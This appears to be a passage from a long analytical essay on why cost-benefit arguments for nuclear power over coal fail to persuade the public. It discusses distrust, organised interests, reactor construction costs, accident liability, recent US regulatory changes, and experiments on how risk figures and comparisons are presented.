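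The participants' reasoning is partly defensible. Someone with good grounds for believing that nuclear waste will leak has some reason to think less of a geologist who says it won't, just as a patient would think less of a doctor who recommended smoking. But a person who discounts every expert they disagree with can never learn from one. The defence also fails when people got their original belief from friends rather than from evidence.

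The theory is better at explaining why a dispute persists than why it starts. Yale Scientific contrasts the flu vaccine, which few Americans disputed at the time, with the vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cancer, which divided them. Both involve needles, drug companies and government advice, so knowing people's values is not enough to predict which one they will fight over. Nuclear power may have become a political symbol because of its links with weapons, or because of who first campaigned against it. If so, the availability cascades that Kuran and Sunstein describe could have started the dispute, and group loyalty could have kept it going.

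Of the theories about trust, cultural cognition is the most discouraging for the comparison between coal and nuclear power. A company can stop keeping secrets and a regulator can publish honest margins of error, but neither can easily change which political side the public associates with reactors. Kahan's later experiment on numeracy and politics suggests that better skills with numbers may not help either. A scientist from the sceptical side might be more persuasive, but only while listeners still saw that scientist as one of their own.

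### Whether distrust comes first

People who distrust the nuclear industry usually think that reactors are dangerous, but it is hard to tell whether either belief caused the other. A person may fear reactors because she distrusts the company that runs them. She may distrust the company because it keeps telling her that something she fears is safe. Or both opinions may come from a general dislike of nuclear power.

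In his review *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2021) concludes that trust matters more for some hazards and groups than for others. He warns that most of the studies are surveys, which give limited information about causes, and calls for more experiments to test whether trust shapes people's attitudes to a technology or results from them.

In Sandman's first experiment, people who found the official untrustworthy also rated the barrels as more dangerous, with a correlation of 0.61. But changing the official's behaviour changed people's trust a good deal and their ratings of the danger only a little. Part of the correlation may therefore exist because people who thought the barrels were dangerous distrusted an official who said they were not.

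*No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* reports a similar result from experiments on health behavior during a pandemic, which raised some participants' trust in science and lowered others'. The two groups ended up with clearly different levels of trust, but this did not change what they intended to do about their health. Following health advice differs from making a decision about a reactor, but in this case a strong correlation in surveys did not mean that increasing trust would change anyone's plans.

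A recent study has also cast doubt on the basic mechanism. In 2000, Siegrist and Cvetkovich reported that people's trust in the authorities was related to the risks and benefits they saw in a hazard only if they felt they knew little about it. This became one of the founding results of the field because it is what one would expect if people rely on trust when they cannot judge for themselves. *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (2024) repeated the study with 1,070 people, who each rated 33 risks, and followed a plan registered in advance. Its results contradicted the original.

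The replication casts doubt on the idea that lack of knowledge decides when trust matters, but it does not show that trust is irrelevant. After further analysis, the researchers suggested that control may matter more than knowledge, and that people depend more on powerful institutions when experience has taught them that they cannot protect themselves from a threat. This could explain why, in Slovic's survey, no other good news raised trust as much as a citizens' board with the power to close the plant. The researchers had not planned this further analysis, so the suggestion needs a separate test.

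Distrust also explains resistance to some parts of the cost-benefit argument better than others. It matters most for the probability of a future meltdown, which nobody outside the industry can easily check, and the Reactor Safety Study overstated its confidence in its estimates. It matters less for the record of past deaths, because European coal remains far deadlier than nuclear power even at the Chernobyl toll that the anti-nuclear group WISE reports. To reject that conclusion, a voter would also have to distrust air pollution researchers, many of whom have no connection with the nuclear industry.

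## The view that costs and organised interests decide the matter

Misjudgement, morality and distrust may explain why cost-benefit arguments fail to change minds, but some economists and political scientists think that changing minds would make little difference. A government that most voters support can lose to a small group that cares more, and a utility with every permit can abandon a reactor because it costs too much.

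### Two thousand households against ten million

Suppose a new reactor would take $20,000 off the value of each of 2,000 nearby homes and save ten million households $10 each. The losses come to $40 million and the gains to $100 million, so the reactor passes a cost-benefit test by $60 million.

A household that stands to lose $20,000 has good reason to attend evening hearings, help hire a lawyer and vote on this issue alone, but one that stands to gain $10 would lose money by taking an hour off work to write to its legislator. Most of the ten million households that would gain will never hear of the project.

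If the gain were $3 each, the total would fall to $30 million and the reactor would fail the cost-benefit test by $10 million. The 2,000 households would fight just as hard, and the ten million would still take no part. A legislator who judged the two reactors by the letters and lawsuits could not tell which one was worth building.

The American economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why the larger group does not pool its money. If each of its ten million members gave $1, the group would have $10 million for a campaign. But each member would get any saving the campaign won whether or not she gave, and her dollar would make no noticeable difference, so she keeps it and the campaign never starts.

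The neighbours have the same problem in a milder form. If each household gives $200 and the resulting $400,000 raises the chance of stopping the reactor by ten percentage points, the campaign is worth $2,000 to each household. Yet a household that kept its $200 would increase its own expected loss by only about $1. Olson argues that a group can overcome this if it can reward the people who help or embarrass those who don't. Neighbours know each other and often have a residents' association. A coal company with $40 million at stake needs no such incentives, because it collects the whole benefit of whatever it spends.

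In the 1970s, the political scientist James Q. Wilson used this idea to sort policies into four types, according to whether people see the costs, and the benefits, as spread thinly or concentrated on a few.

| Who gains | Who pays | Wilson's name for the politics | An energy example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many, a little each | Many, a little each | Majoritarian | A carbon tax whose revenue goes back to every household |
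| A few, a lot each | A few, a lot each | Interest-group | Gas and coal producers fighting over rules for power plants |
| A few, a lot each | Many, a little each | Client | A utility that bills all its customers for a reactor it is still building |
| Many, a little each | A few, a lot each | Entrepreneurial | A reactor that replaces a coal plant upwind of a city |

The 2,000 households belong in the last row. Wilson called this kind of politics entrepreneurial because such a policy usually passes only if a politician, campaigner or journalist rouses the people who would gain, often after a scandal. The United States passed strict clean air laws this way in the 1970s, despite opposition from well-organised industries, so small groups facing large losses do not always block a policy.

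The scheme explains local resistance better than national opposition. Organisers counted 250,000 people at marches against nuclear power in German cities on one Saturday in March 2011, and most of them did not live near a reactor. By Olson's reasoning they should have stayed at home, but people also march out of conviction, which his calculation leaves out.

Organised interests sometimes support reactors too. Towns with a reactor often lobby to keep it open because they would lose jobs and tax revenue if it closed.

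### What reactors cost to build

A reactor can also fail without an organised opponent. The two newest American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, and the newest French one, Flamanville 3 in Normandy, all cost far more than their owners planned.

| | Vogtle 3 and 4 | Flamanville 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost expected at the start | About $14 billion | €3.3 billion |
| Final cost | About $35 billion | €23.7 billion |
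| Planned opening | 2016 and 2017 | 2012 |
| Actual opening | 2023 and 2024 | Connected to the grid in December 2024 |
| Capacity | About 2,200 megawatts | About 1,600 megawatts |

The French figures are not quite comparable, because the first excludes interest during construction, while the last, from France's national audit court in 2025, includes it and uses 2023 prices. EDF, the owner, put the construction cost alone at €13.2 billion in 2015 prices, still several times the plan.

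If Vogtle's owners recover $35 billion over 40 years at 7% interest, and the reactors run 90% of the time, construction costs about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If construction had cost $14 billion, that figure would have been 6 cents. Running a reactor adds roughly 3 cents.

The next table compares those costs with the harm from other plants, in cents per kilowatt-hour. It values each death at $14.2 million, the official American figure, and each tonne of carbon dioxide at $190, the US government's estimate under President Biden. For deaths per terawatt-hour, it uses the American rate of 15 for coal and Lang's rate of 4 for gas. The building and running costs for gas and coal are round figures.

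| Source | Building and running | Deaths | Carbon dioxide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, at Vogtle's planned cost | 9 | 0.04 | 0 | 9 |
| Nuclear, at Vogtle's final cost | 18 | 0.04 | 0 | 18 |
| New gas plant | 5 | 5.7 | 7.6 | 18.3 |
| Existing coal plant | 4 | 21.3 | 19 | 44.3 |

Even at Vogtle's final cost, nuclear power easily beats coal. The familiar argument about safety was sound, but it compared nuclear power with coal, the weakest alternative. American utilities choosing between new plants were building gas, which is much harder to beat. At the planned cost, a reactor beats gas even without a price on carbon dioxide. At the final cost, it only matches gas if the carbon price is high, and it loses by more than 7 cents if there is no carbon price.

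A utility also pays only the costs in the first column. It saves no money when its reactor prevents deaths downwind, so unless the law charges its competitors for pollution, it compares 18 cents with 5, or at best 9 with 5. Voters who are convinced by the whole table don't change that comparison unless they get a law passed.

Georgia built its reactors through what Wilson would call client politics, in which a few companies gained a great deal while more than two million customers each paid somewhat more every month. A 2009 state law let Georgia Power, the main owner, bill its customers for financing the reactors years before they generated any electricity, and the federal government guaranteed about $12 billion in loans for the project. But in November 2025, after a campaign about electricity bills, voters replaced two of the five commissioners who regulate the company's prices.

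### Who pays for an accident

Opponents of nuclear power often say that its price leaves out the cost of a disaster. The US Price-Anderson Act has limited what reactor owners must pay for an accident since 1957. Each site carries $500 million of insurance, and after a larger accident the owners of all American reactors contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide how to handle claims beyond that. France limits an operator's liability to €700 million.

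Japan sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but a company can pay only as much as it has. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi could not pay for the accident, and the government took control of the company in 2012. By late 2023 the government's estimate of the cost of compensation, clean-up and dismantling had reached 23.4 trillion yen, or about $160 billion, which is ten times what the American arrangement would provide.

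The liability limit can be a small subsidy even if it is unfair to victims. If each reactor has a one-in-10,000 chance of such an accident every year, the uncovered $144 billion has an expected cost of about $14 million a year per reactor, or less than 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office used lower accident probabilities and valued the subsidy at only about $600,000 a year per reactor. Both figures are tiny compared with the cost of building a reactor. They may still understate how much the limit matters to a company, because a company that a single accident could bankrupt does not judge that risk by its expected cost.

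The deaths-per-terawatt-hour comparison also leaves out ruined land and lost homes. Belarus estimated its losses from Chernobyl at $235 billion over thirty years. Its government had reasons to estimate high, but the figure excludes losses in Ukraine and Russia. Adding Fukushima's $160 billion and dividing by all the nuclear electricity in Our World in Data's calculation gives about $4 million per terawatt-hour. The deaths in the standard nuclear figure come to only $0.4 million per terawatt-hour. Comparing deaths therefore misses about nine-tenths of the recorded damage from nuclear accidents.

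The correction does little to strengthen the case for coal. The missing damage adds 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour to the cost of nuclear power, far less than even the US National Research Council's low estimate of 3.2 cents for the damage from coal.

### What Fukushima cost outside the reactor

About 160,000 people left their homes after the Fukushima accident, some on official orders and some by choice. The oldest and sickest suffered most. Tanigawa and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2012 that more than 50 patients died during or soon after the evacuation of hospitals and nursing homes, from causes such as hypothermia and dehydration. Buses carried some of them for hours without medical staff. Most of the 2,313 deaths that the Japanese government attributes to the evacuation happened over the following years, among people who had lost their homes, doctors and neighbours.

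In 2017, Waddington and colleagues compared the life expectancy that Fukushima evacuees gained by avoiding radiation with the cost of relocating them, and found it hard to justify relocating anyone on those grounds. Officials in March 2011 did not know how much more radioactive material would escape, and leaving people in place could have looked reckless. But anyone who counts the evacuation deaths as deaths from nuclear power is counting the results of the decision to move people away from radiation as well as the results of the accident.

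Japan then shut down its other reactors, and none ran for almost two years from September 2013. Utilities burned imported gas, coal and oil instead and raised their prices. Prices rose by different amounts in different regions, by as much as 38% in one, partly because some regions had relied more on nuclear power. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, a 2019 working paper by the economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, uses these differences to estimate how much less electricity people used as it became more expensive, and whether more people died in cold weather where prices had risen further.

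A study of 21 Japanese cities found that higher electricity prices led people to use less electricity and that deaths in very cold weather rose. It estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in those cities, which had 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,600.

One study concluded that stopping Japan's reactors killed more people than the Fukushima accident. That conclusion depends on extrapolation, because the study's estimate of 1,280 deaths from higher electricity prices in the areas it covered is lower than the government's count of 2,313 evacuation deaths. The extrapolated figure of 4,600 for the whole country is a rough guess, since the rest of Japan has different weather and housing. The shutdown could also cause deaths in ways other than through prices. The government urged people to save electricity,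 and He and Tanaka found in a separate study that regions with stricter saving targets had more deaths on extremely hot days, as people used less air conditioning.

Nuclear power's death rate depends on whether those deaths are attributed to it. Counting all 4,600 would raise the rate from 0.028 to about 0.08 deaths per terawatt-hour. Supporters of nuclear power would attribute them to the shutdown, a political choice made after a frightening accident. Either way, the people who died in cold rooms had little to do with the dispute, and no organisation represented them in it.

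### Whether fear raised the price

If public fear caused the high costs that stopped reactors, then cost and fear are parts of the same explanation. The best test is reactors that faced high costs or public fear, but not both.

Between 2012 and 2018 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed 14 large new reactors at eight sites. Only the two at Vogtle have started up. Construction of two in South Carolina stopped in 2017 after their owners had spent about $9 billion. The owners of the other ten never started full construction, though no referendum or refused permit had blocked them. Shale drilling had made gas cheap, electricity demand had stopped growing, and Vogtle's rising costs were discouraging other owners.

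The money to build existing reactors has already been spent, so building costs explain less about a decision to close one. Wisconsin's Kewaunee reactor closed in 2013 with 20 years left on its licence because its owner could not sell its electricity at a profit. Germany closed its reactors by law, regardless of what they could have earned. Either a lack of profit or a political decision can therefore close a reactor on its own.

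Costs and organised interests can also combine. Critics of nuclear regulation begin their argument with the linear no-threshold model, under which every dose of radiation carries some risk. American regulators used it to derive the rule that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). No dose is low enough for operators to stop reducing it, and what counts as reasonable depends partly on what they can afford. Jack Devanney, an engineer, argues in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) that a cheaper reactor lets the regulator demand more, which uses up the savings.

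Bernard Cohen, a physicist who defended nuclear power, wrote in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that new safety requirements between the early and late 1970s raised the steel needed for an equivalent American plant by 41%, the concrete by 27% and the piping by 50%. When a rule changed, builders often had to tear out finished work while paying interest on their loans.

Other research attributes less of the rise in nuclear costs to regulation. Eash-Gates and colleagues analysed five decades of American nuclear construction in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020). Soft costs such as supervising workers, rather than reactor hardware, caused more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety regulation. On recent projects, workers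 were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

South Korea also counts against the critics' theory. It built reactors at stable or falling cost for decades, with repeated designs and experienced crews, even though the ALARA principle applies worldwide. A rule common to both countries cannot alone explain why American plants became so expensive.

Vogtle's builders started before they had finished the detailed design, received faulty prefabricated sections and lost their main contractor, Westinghouse, to bankruptcy in 2017. Flamanville's builders had to repair defective welds. These are failures of management, but strict rules made them more expensive, since a weld that might pass in a gas plant has to be redone in a reactor. Fear may also have contributed indirectly by making reactor construction rare, which leaves a country with few people who know how to do it. France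 had not started a reactor since 1991 when it began Flamanville in 2007. However, American utilities had stopped ordering reactors in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, and eventually cancelled every one they had ordered since 1974. Slower growth in demand and high interest rates had already damaged the business by then.

### The American rules since 2025

The US government is now trying to remove the costs that regulation adds to nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and ALARA. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* notes that the order called the model "flawed". The order aims to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050.

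The regulator did part of what the order suggested. Its proposal of July 2026 would replace ALARA with a graded approach, requiring operators to do more as doses approach the legal limits. But according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the regulator concluded that science does not currently support a threshold below which radiation is categorically safe. The proposal would therefore keep the no-threshold model but drop the rule built on it. The Energy Department had already abandoned ALARA in January 2026, citing "economic and operational burdens" (quoted by Pillsbury, another law firm).

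The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the dose limits are not changing. The basic limits would stay the same, but the NRC's proposal would let some workers exceed certain annual limits if their dose over several years stayed low enough, and would allow case-by-case exceptions to the public limit.

One test of the critics' theory is the agency's own estimate that the proposal would save the industry about $9.53 million a year. If all of that went to the country's roughly 95 reactors, and none to the hospitals and laboratories that the rules also cover, each reactor would save about $100,000 a year, or around a thousandth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. The agency adds that it could not put a figure on every saving. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports that Nieh expects no major changes at existing large reactors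 but thinks companies designing small ones could move faster. ALARA may matter more for a new design, whose shielding can still be changed, than for a plant built forty years ago. But nothing in the estimate suggests that ALARA accounts for much of Vogtle's extra $21 billion.

Changes to licensing could matter more. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal published the same month. In October the NRC made it easier for companies to rely on earlier Energy Department or War Department approval of a demonstration reactor. It also shortened the hearings in which opponents contest a licence. These often took years, but the agency now aims to finish most in about a year and the simplest in about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings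 will start as soon as the agency accepts an objection, without waiting for its staff to finish their technical review.

A hearing is one of the few places where a small group such as Olson's 2,000 households has real power, because it can cause expensive delays. A company that has spent $14 billion at 7% interest loses almost $1 billion for each year it waits. A deadline for hearings removes much of that power without changing anybody's opinion about radiation. If reactors are now built quickly where the neighbours still object, that will be good evidence that persuasion was secondary.

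### A missing column at the Environmental Protection Agency

In January 2026 newspapers reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would stop counting the value of lives saved by cleaner air. EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a rule on pollution from gas turbines, largely confirms this, stating that the agency "is no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone". PM2.5 means fine particles, which cause most of the deaths from coal. The agency will still estimate tonnes of pollution, but it will not put a monetary value on the effects until it trusts its models enough to do so.

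The same document still puts a dollar figure on companies' costs, calculating that the turbine rule will save them between $34 million and $87 million over eight years, but it gives none for the health benefits. Reilly (2026), in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, calls the omission a major break from precedent.

The New York Times headline *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) is slightly overstated. A spokesperson told Axios that declining to put a money value on health effects does not mean ignoring them. Still, officials who total costs and benefits in dollars will in practice count effects without a dollar value as zero.

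The EPA's stated reason is uncertainty. It argues that single figures gave the public a false sense of precision, especially now that the air is cleaner, and it questions whether it can reliably estimate the benefits of reductions below the legal air quality standard. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, by economists at the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, answers each point. According to the paper, past analyses gave ranges as well as single figures, and expert panels have repeatedly supported a no-threshold relationship between fine particles and deaths. Its best argument is that the agency spends only six lines on the uncertainty of its cost estimates and publishes those anyway, since an agency consistently worried about false precision would have withheld both cost and benefit estimates.

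The New York Times reports that the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, had pressed for changes to what it considered faults in the agency's cost-benefit analyses. Aaron Szabo, the head of the air office, had worked for a firm whose clients included an oil refiners' association that opposed stricter limits on fine particles. A spokeswoman said that he had consulted ethics officials and recused himself from potential conflicts. This does not prove that lobbying caused the decision, but the case closely fits Wilson's client politics, because a few companies save money while many people each breathe slightly dirtier air.

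Leaving health benefits blank would also make coal look about 4 times as deadly as nuclear power instead of 870 times. Without the deaths from air pollution, coal's rate would fall from 24.62 deaths per terawatt-hour to 0.12.

In September 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency repealed most of its 2024 limits on greenhouse gases from power plants, which it estimated would save up to $310 billion (EPA, 2026). *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, by Fann, Mork and Hubbell at Resources for the Future, estimates that the lost health benefits from this repeal alone are worth more than double the savings. It also projects 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050 from the repeal together with finished and proposed changes to vehicle rules. These estimates depend on long-range models of the electricity system and could be badly wrong. But the agency offered no estimate of its own for the deaths,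 so its accounts included no such figure to weigh against the $310 billion.

Counting the omitted benefits would not always favour the stricter rule. The agency also repealed its 2024 standards for mercury and other toxic pollutants from coal plants. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* gives the Biden administration's estimates for those standards: $300 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits, against $860 million in costs to companies. The estimated costs exceeded the benefits by $430 million, so anyone defending the standards had to appeal to harms that nobody had given a dollar value.

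## What happens when people are given the numbers

If people oppose nuclear power because they misjudge its danger, correct figures should change some of their minds. Since the 1980s researchers have tested this by giving people statistics, at first mostly about incinerators, asbestos and radon, and more recently about reactors. The results depend on whether the researchers measure beliefs, attitudes or votes.

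People whose job is to explain risks tend to learn this slowly. Fischhoff (1995), in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, listed the strategies they go through, each of which they hope will be enough:

1. Get the numbers right.
2. Tell people the numbers.
3. Explain what the numbers mean.
4. Show people that they have accepted similar risks before.
5. Show people that it is a good deal for them.
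6. Treat people nicely.
7. Make people partners.
8. Do all of the above.

Fischhoff, who had worked with Slovic on the early studies of risk perception, admitted that the order was speculative. He warned that specialists often present figures in the form in which they produced them, and that listeners who cannot follow them may decide the specialists are out of touch or hiding something.

He advised concentrating on the few figures that could change a listener's decision. One researcher modelled patients' decisions about surgery on an artery in the neck and found that only a few of the many possible side effects made a practical difference. By that test, coal's death rate matters a great deal to a voter who thinks the alternative to a reactor is a coal plant, but hardly at all to one who thinks it is a wind farm.

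### A plain summary and a comparison with smoking

Freudenburg and Rursch (1994), in *The Risks of “Putting the Numbers in Context”*, tested how two messages about a hazardous waste incinerator affected people's stated willingness to vote for it in a local referendum. A simplified statistical summary of the risks raised willingness modestly, while a comparison with the risks of smoking lowered it slightly. The difference between the two messages was statistically significant.

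The misjudgment view predicts the modest gain from the summary. The smoking result is harder to explain on that view, because a familiar comparison should make a small risk easier to grasp. The vote was also hypothetical, and nobody was campaigning against the incinerator.

Fischhoff thought such comparisons annoy people because they usually imply that someone who already takes one risk has no reason to refuse a new one that is no greater. This ignores the benefit she gets from the old risk. People can sensibly accept a large risk that brings a large benefit and still refuse a small one that brings them nothing. Fischhoff thought there was little evidence for the common complaint that people who refuse small risks want zero risk.

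This objection applies less to the comparison between coal and nuclear power, because both produce electricity and a country may have to choose between them. It applies fully to claims that living near a reactor is safer than driving or smoking. The comparison with meteors in the Reactor Safety Study's summary had the same fault, because Americans were not choosing between reactors and meteors.

### Which comparisons people accept

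The usual argument for risk comparisons is that people lack a feel for small probabilities. *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, a guide on Sandman's website, says that most people know how long three feet is but not how risky a lifetime risk of 0.047 is. In 1988 Vincent Covello, Sandman and Slovic wrote a manual for managers of chemical plants that sorted comparisons by how acceptable the public would find them. They warned in capital letters that managers could severely damage their own credibility by using the manual's table of risk figures for comparisons.

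The warnings were based more on experience than on tests. In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) asked four groups of people to judge the manual's 14 examples of statements a factory manager might make about his plant. The groups' judgments did not correlate with the manual's predictions. People rated comparisons between unrelated risks fairly well, although critics had attacked such comparisons for years.

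In the original scenario, the manager was preparing to talk to people who were not angry with him. *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?* (Johnson, 2003) therefore tested the statements on over 200 New Jersey residents in two versions, the original and one with local risks, an unfamiliar manager and an angry town. The manual's predictions failed in both versions, and more than half of all the ratings were positive.

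In a further study, *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims*, Johnson (2004) found that 303 residents gave every comparison good ratings on average, even when the manager added, "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you." But reading the comparisons did not significantly lower their estimates of the factory's risks. It raised their estimates of its benefits, as the affect heuristic predicts.

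Giving people numbers may not reliably change how they judge benefits. Efendic (2021), in *Risky therefore not beneficial*, found that judgments of risk were easier to shift than judgments of benefit.

### The asbestos jury

Risk comparisons are less persuasive when someone argues against them. In *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (Slovic, Kraus and Covello, 1990), 117 people played jurors in the trial of a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school. They all learned that three years at the school raised a pupil's lifetime chance of dying from asbestos by 0.23 in a million.

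One group saw only that figure. Another also saw a table of other lifetime risks per million people, including 88,000 deaths from smoking a pack a day for 20 years, 170 from drinking a diet soft drink every day and 11 from eating peanut butter every day. An expert for the company explained the table and said he would happily send his own family to the school. A third group saw all this and then read a reply from an expert for the school.

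| What the jurors saw | Jurors | Average risk rating (1 to 7) | Share finding the company guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk figure alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The figure and the comparisons | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| The figure, the comparisons and the reply | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The figure alone did not reassure people, although a risk of 0.23 in a million is tiny. The comparisons reassured them, but the effect vanished when the other side's expert replied.

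That expert accepted that the danger might be very low, and most of his reply was about other objections. He argued that taking one risk does not oblige anyone to take a smaller one, that children had not chosen to breathe asbestos, and that no risk is acceptable if it brings no benefit or if something safer would do the same job. These are close to the moral objections to cost-benefit analysis. However, he also said that the average reading might miss higher levels during repairs, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of his moral points from the effect of his factual one.

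The researchers also showed the comparisons to the first group after they had given their verdict. Of the 30 jurors, 21 lowered their rating of the risk and none raised it, but only two switched their verdict on the company from guilty to not guilty.

Unusually large effects in small studies tend to shrink when the study is repeated, and this one did. Johnson (2002) used the same materials in *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict* and found that the comparisons and the reply still moved people in opposite directions, but much less strongly. People's backgrounds and their general beliefs about risk, such as how likely someone is to get cancer after exposure to a carcinogen, mattered more than anything they read during the trial.

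Johnson also tried a version in which the company's expert addressed the likely criticisms in advance. People who read this version seemed less likely to change their minds after the reply. A supporter of nuclear power could do the same by bringing up the delayed cancers from Chernobyl before an opponent does.

### Showing where a number stands

A number may also fail to persuade people because they have nothing to compare it with. In an experiment published in 1998, 1,402 homeowners in North and South Carolina read a fictional news story about radiation in houses, followed by an imaginary reading for their own home. In one story, the radiation came from radon, a natural gas, and gave them a 4% lifetime chance of lung cancer. In another, it came from concrete in their foundations that someone had illegally made with sand used to cover spent reactor fuel. That radiation gave them a one in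 100,000 chance, but residents had reason to distrust the state official in charge.

The researchers added up four answers about how dangerous and frightening the reading seemed, which gave a score between 4 and 23.

| What people learned about their home | Radon | Nuclear waste |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of lung cancer (4% or one in 100,000) | 13.88 | 12.57 |
| The chance of lung cancer, ten times higher for radon and ten times lower for nuclear waste | 16.16 | 11.99 |
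| How the level compared with natural background radiation, without the chance of cancer | 16.45 | 10.94 |
| The chance of cancer and a chart | 15.76 | 10.45 |

Bare statistics had little effect on the scores in the first row. The radon was 4,000 times as dangerous as the nuclear waste, but their scores differed by only 1.3 points, a gap small enough to be chance. Cutting the risk from the waste to one in a million made no significant difference either.

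Two other ways of presenting the reading worked much better. Some people learned that the radiation from the waste was 200 times weaker than ordinary background radiation. Others got a chart showing a ladder of radiation levels, the risk at each level, some familiar causes of death and the level at which the government advises action. A red arrow marked their own home. Both made the waste seem less threatening and people less inclined to pay to remove it or to move away. The chart lowered the score by about two points whether the story was about illegal nuclear waste or about sand that turned out to be naturally radioactive, so it still worked when people were angry.

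The scale chosen for the ladder strongly affects the result. The nuclear waste reading of 0.002 units was at the bottom of a ladder from 0 to 10, but it would have been halfway up a ladder from 0 to 0.004. A comparison with background radiation can also mislead, because a level far below background may still be worth avoiding if the background itself is harmful. In this case both methods moved people's views in the right direction, and an independent university scientist whom most readers trusted had measured the radiation.

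The same method suits Chernobyl, because the average European received far less radiation from the accident than from natural sources. The experiment measured people's beliefs about a danger at home and what they would do about it, but not whether their opinion of nuclear power improved.

Seeing several dangers at once may help too. In *Engaging with Comparative Risk Appraisals*, Rocks, Schubert and colleagues (2017) asked 2,065 people in England to assess 12 environmental risks, such as flooding, pesticides and foot and mouth disease. People's assessments differed from those of government experts when they considered the risks one at a time, but they ranked the risks in much the same order as the experts when they could see all 12 together and adjust their answers.

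Respondents ranked air quality second, just behind flooding, which suggests that the public does not ignore dirty air when it is on the list. But the combined scores ran only from 4.1 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale, so people saw little difference between the greatest risk and the least. The sample was also better educated than the country as a whole.

### Whether skill with numbers helps

Perhaps figures fail to persuade because many people struggle with them. If so, people who are good with numbers should agree more, whatever their politics. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 1,111 American adults. Each read a table of results from an invented experiment, which was about either a skin cream or a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

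The table was deliberately hard to read. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* (2024) has a version with these numbers:

| | Cities where crime rose | Cities where crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants have to calculate the last column themselves. Many people compare 223 with 107, or 223 with 75, and conclude that gun control increases crime. The correct comparison is between the two percentages, and it supports the opposite conclusion.

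People who scored higher on a test of numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of using it, did much better on the skin cream question. On the handgun question, answers split along party lines, and the split was wider among those with the highest scores. Kahan and his co-authors concluded that people who are good with numbers use that skill selectively, to reach the answer their own side prefers. They thought this made sense for each individual, because one citizen's mistake about gun policy changes nothing, while disagreeing with her friends could do her a good deal of harm.

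If that were right, explaining the death rates better could make matters worse, since the opponents who understood them best would also be best at explaining them away. But the result has mostly failed to hold up. *I'll See It When I Believe It* (Nurse and Grant, 2019) did find a similar pattern in Australia with data about climate change. However, *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found that politics affected people's answers but did not find that numeracy increased the effect. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire and colleagues, 2022) found no political bias when 1,114 people read tables about subjects such as masks and vaccines.

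Kahan and Peters replied that small, unrepresentative samples could explain the failed replications, and a 2017 guest post for Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, asked whether Ballarini and Sloman's study was a convincing replication. To address this objection, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, twice as many as in the original study, after checking with one of the original researchers that the sample would be good enough. They used the original numbers and five contested subjects, including gun control, health care and taxes.

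People were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Those who were better with numbers read it more accurately, by the same margin whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control, the subject of the original study, the gap between people whose politics the answer suited and those whose politics it didn't was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half, though the difference between those two gaps could have been due to chance.

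This is good news for people who want to explain risks with figures, but it has limited bearing on nuclear power. None of the five topics was energy. Participants had to say what a table showed, and a person can read a table correctly without believing the data or changing her mind about the policy. The comparison between coal and nuclear power is also much easier to read than the gun table because the analyst has already worked out the rates, so a voter who rejects it has probably not made an arithmetic mistake.

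### How long a number lasts

Most of these experiments measured people's opinions within minutes of giving them the figures, but a campaigner needs the effect to last until polling day. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, tested how quickly it wears off. Participants learned about imaginary products either from a statistic summarizing many reviews or from a story about a single review. They reported their beliefs immediately and again a day later. By then, the effect of a statistic on their beliefs had shrunk by 73% on average, and the effect of a story by 32%.

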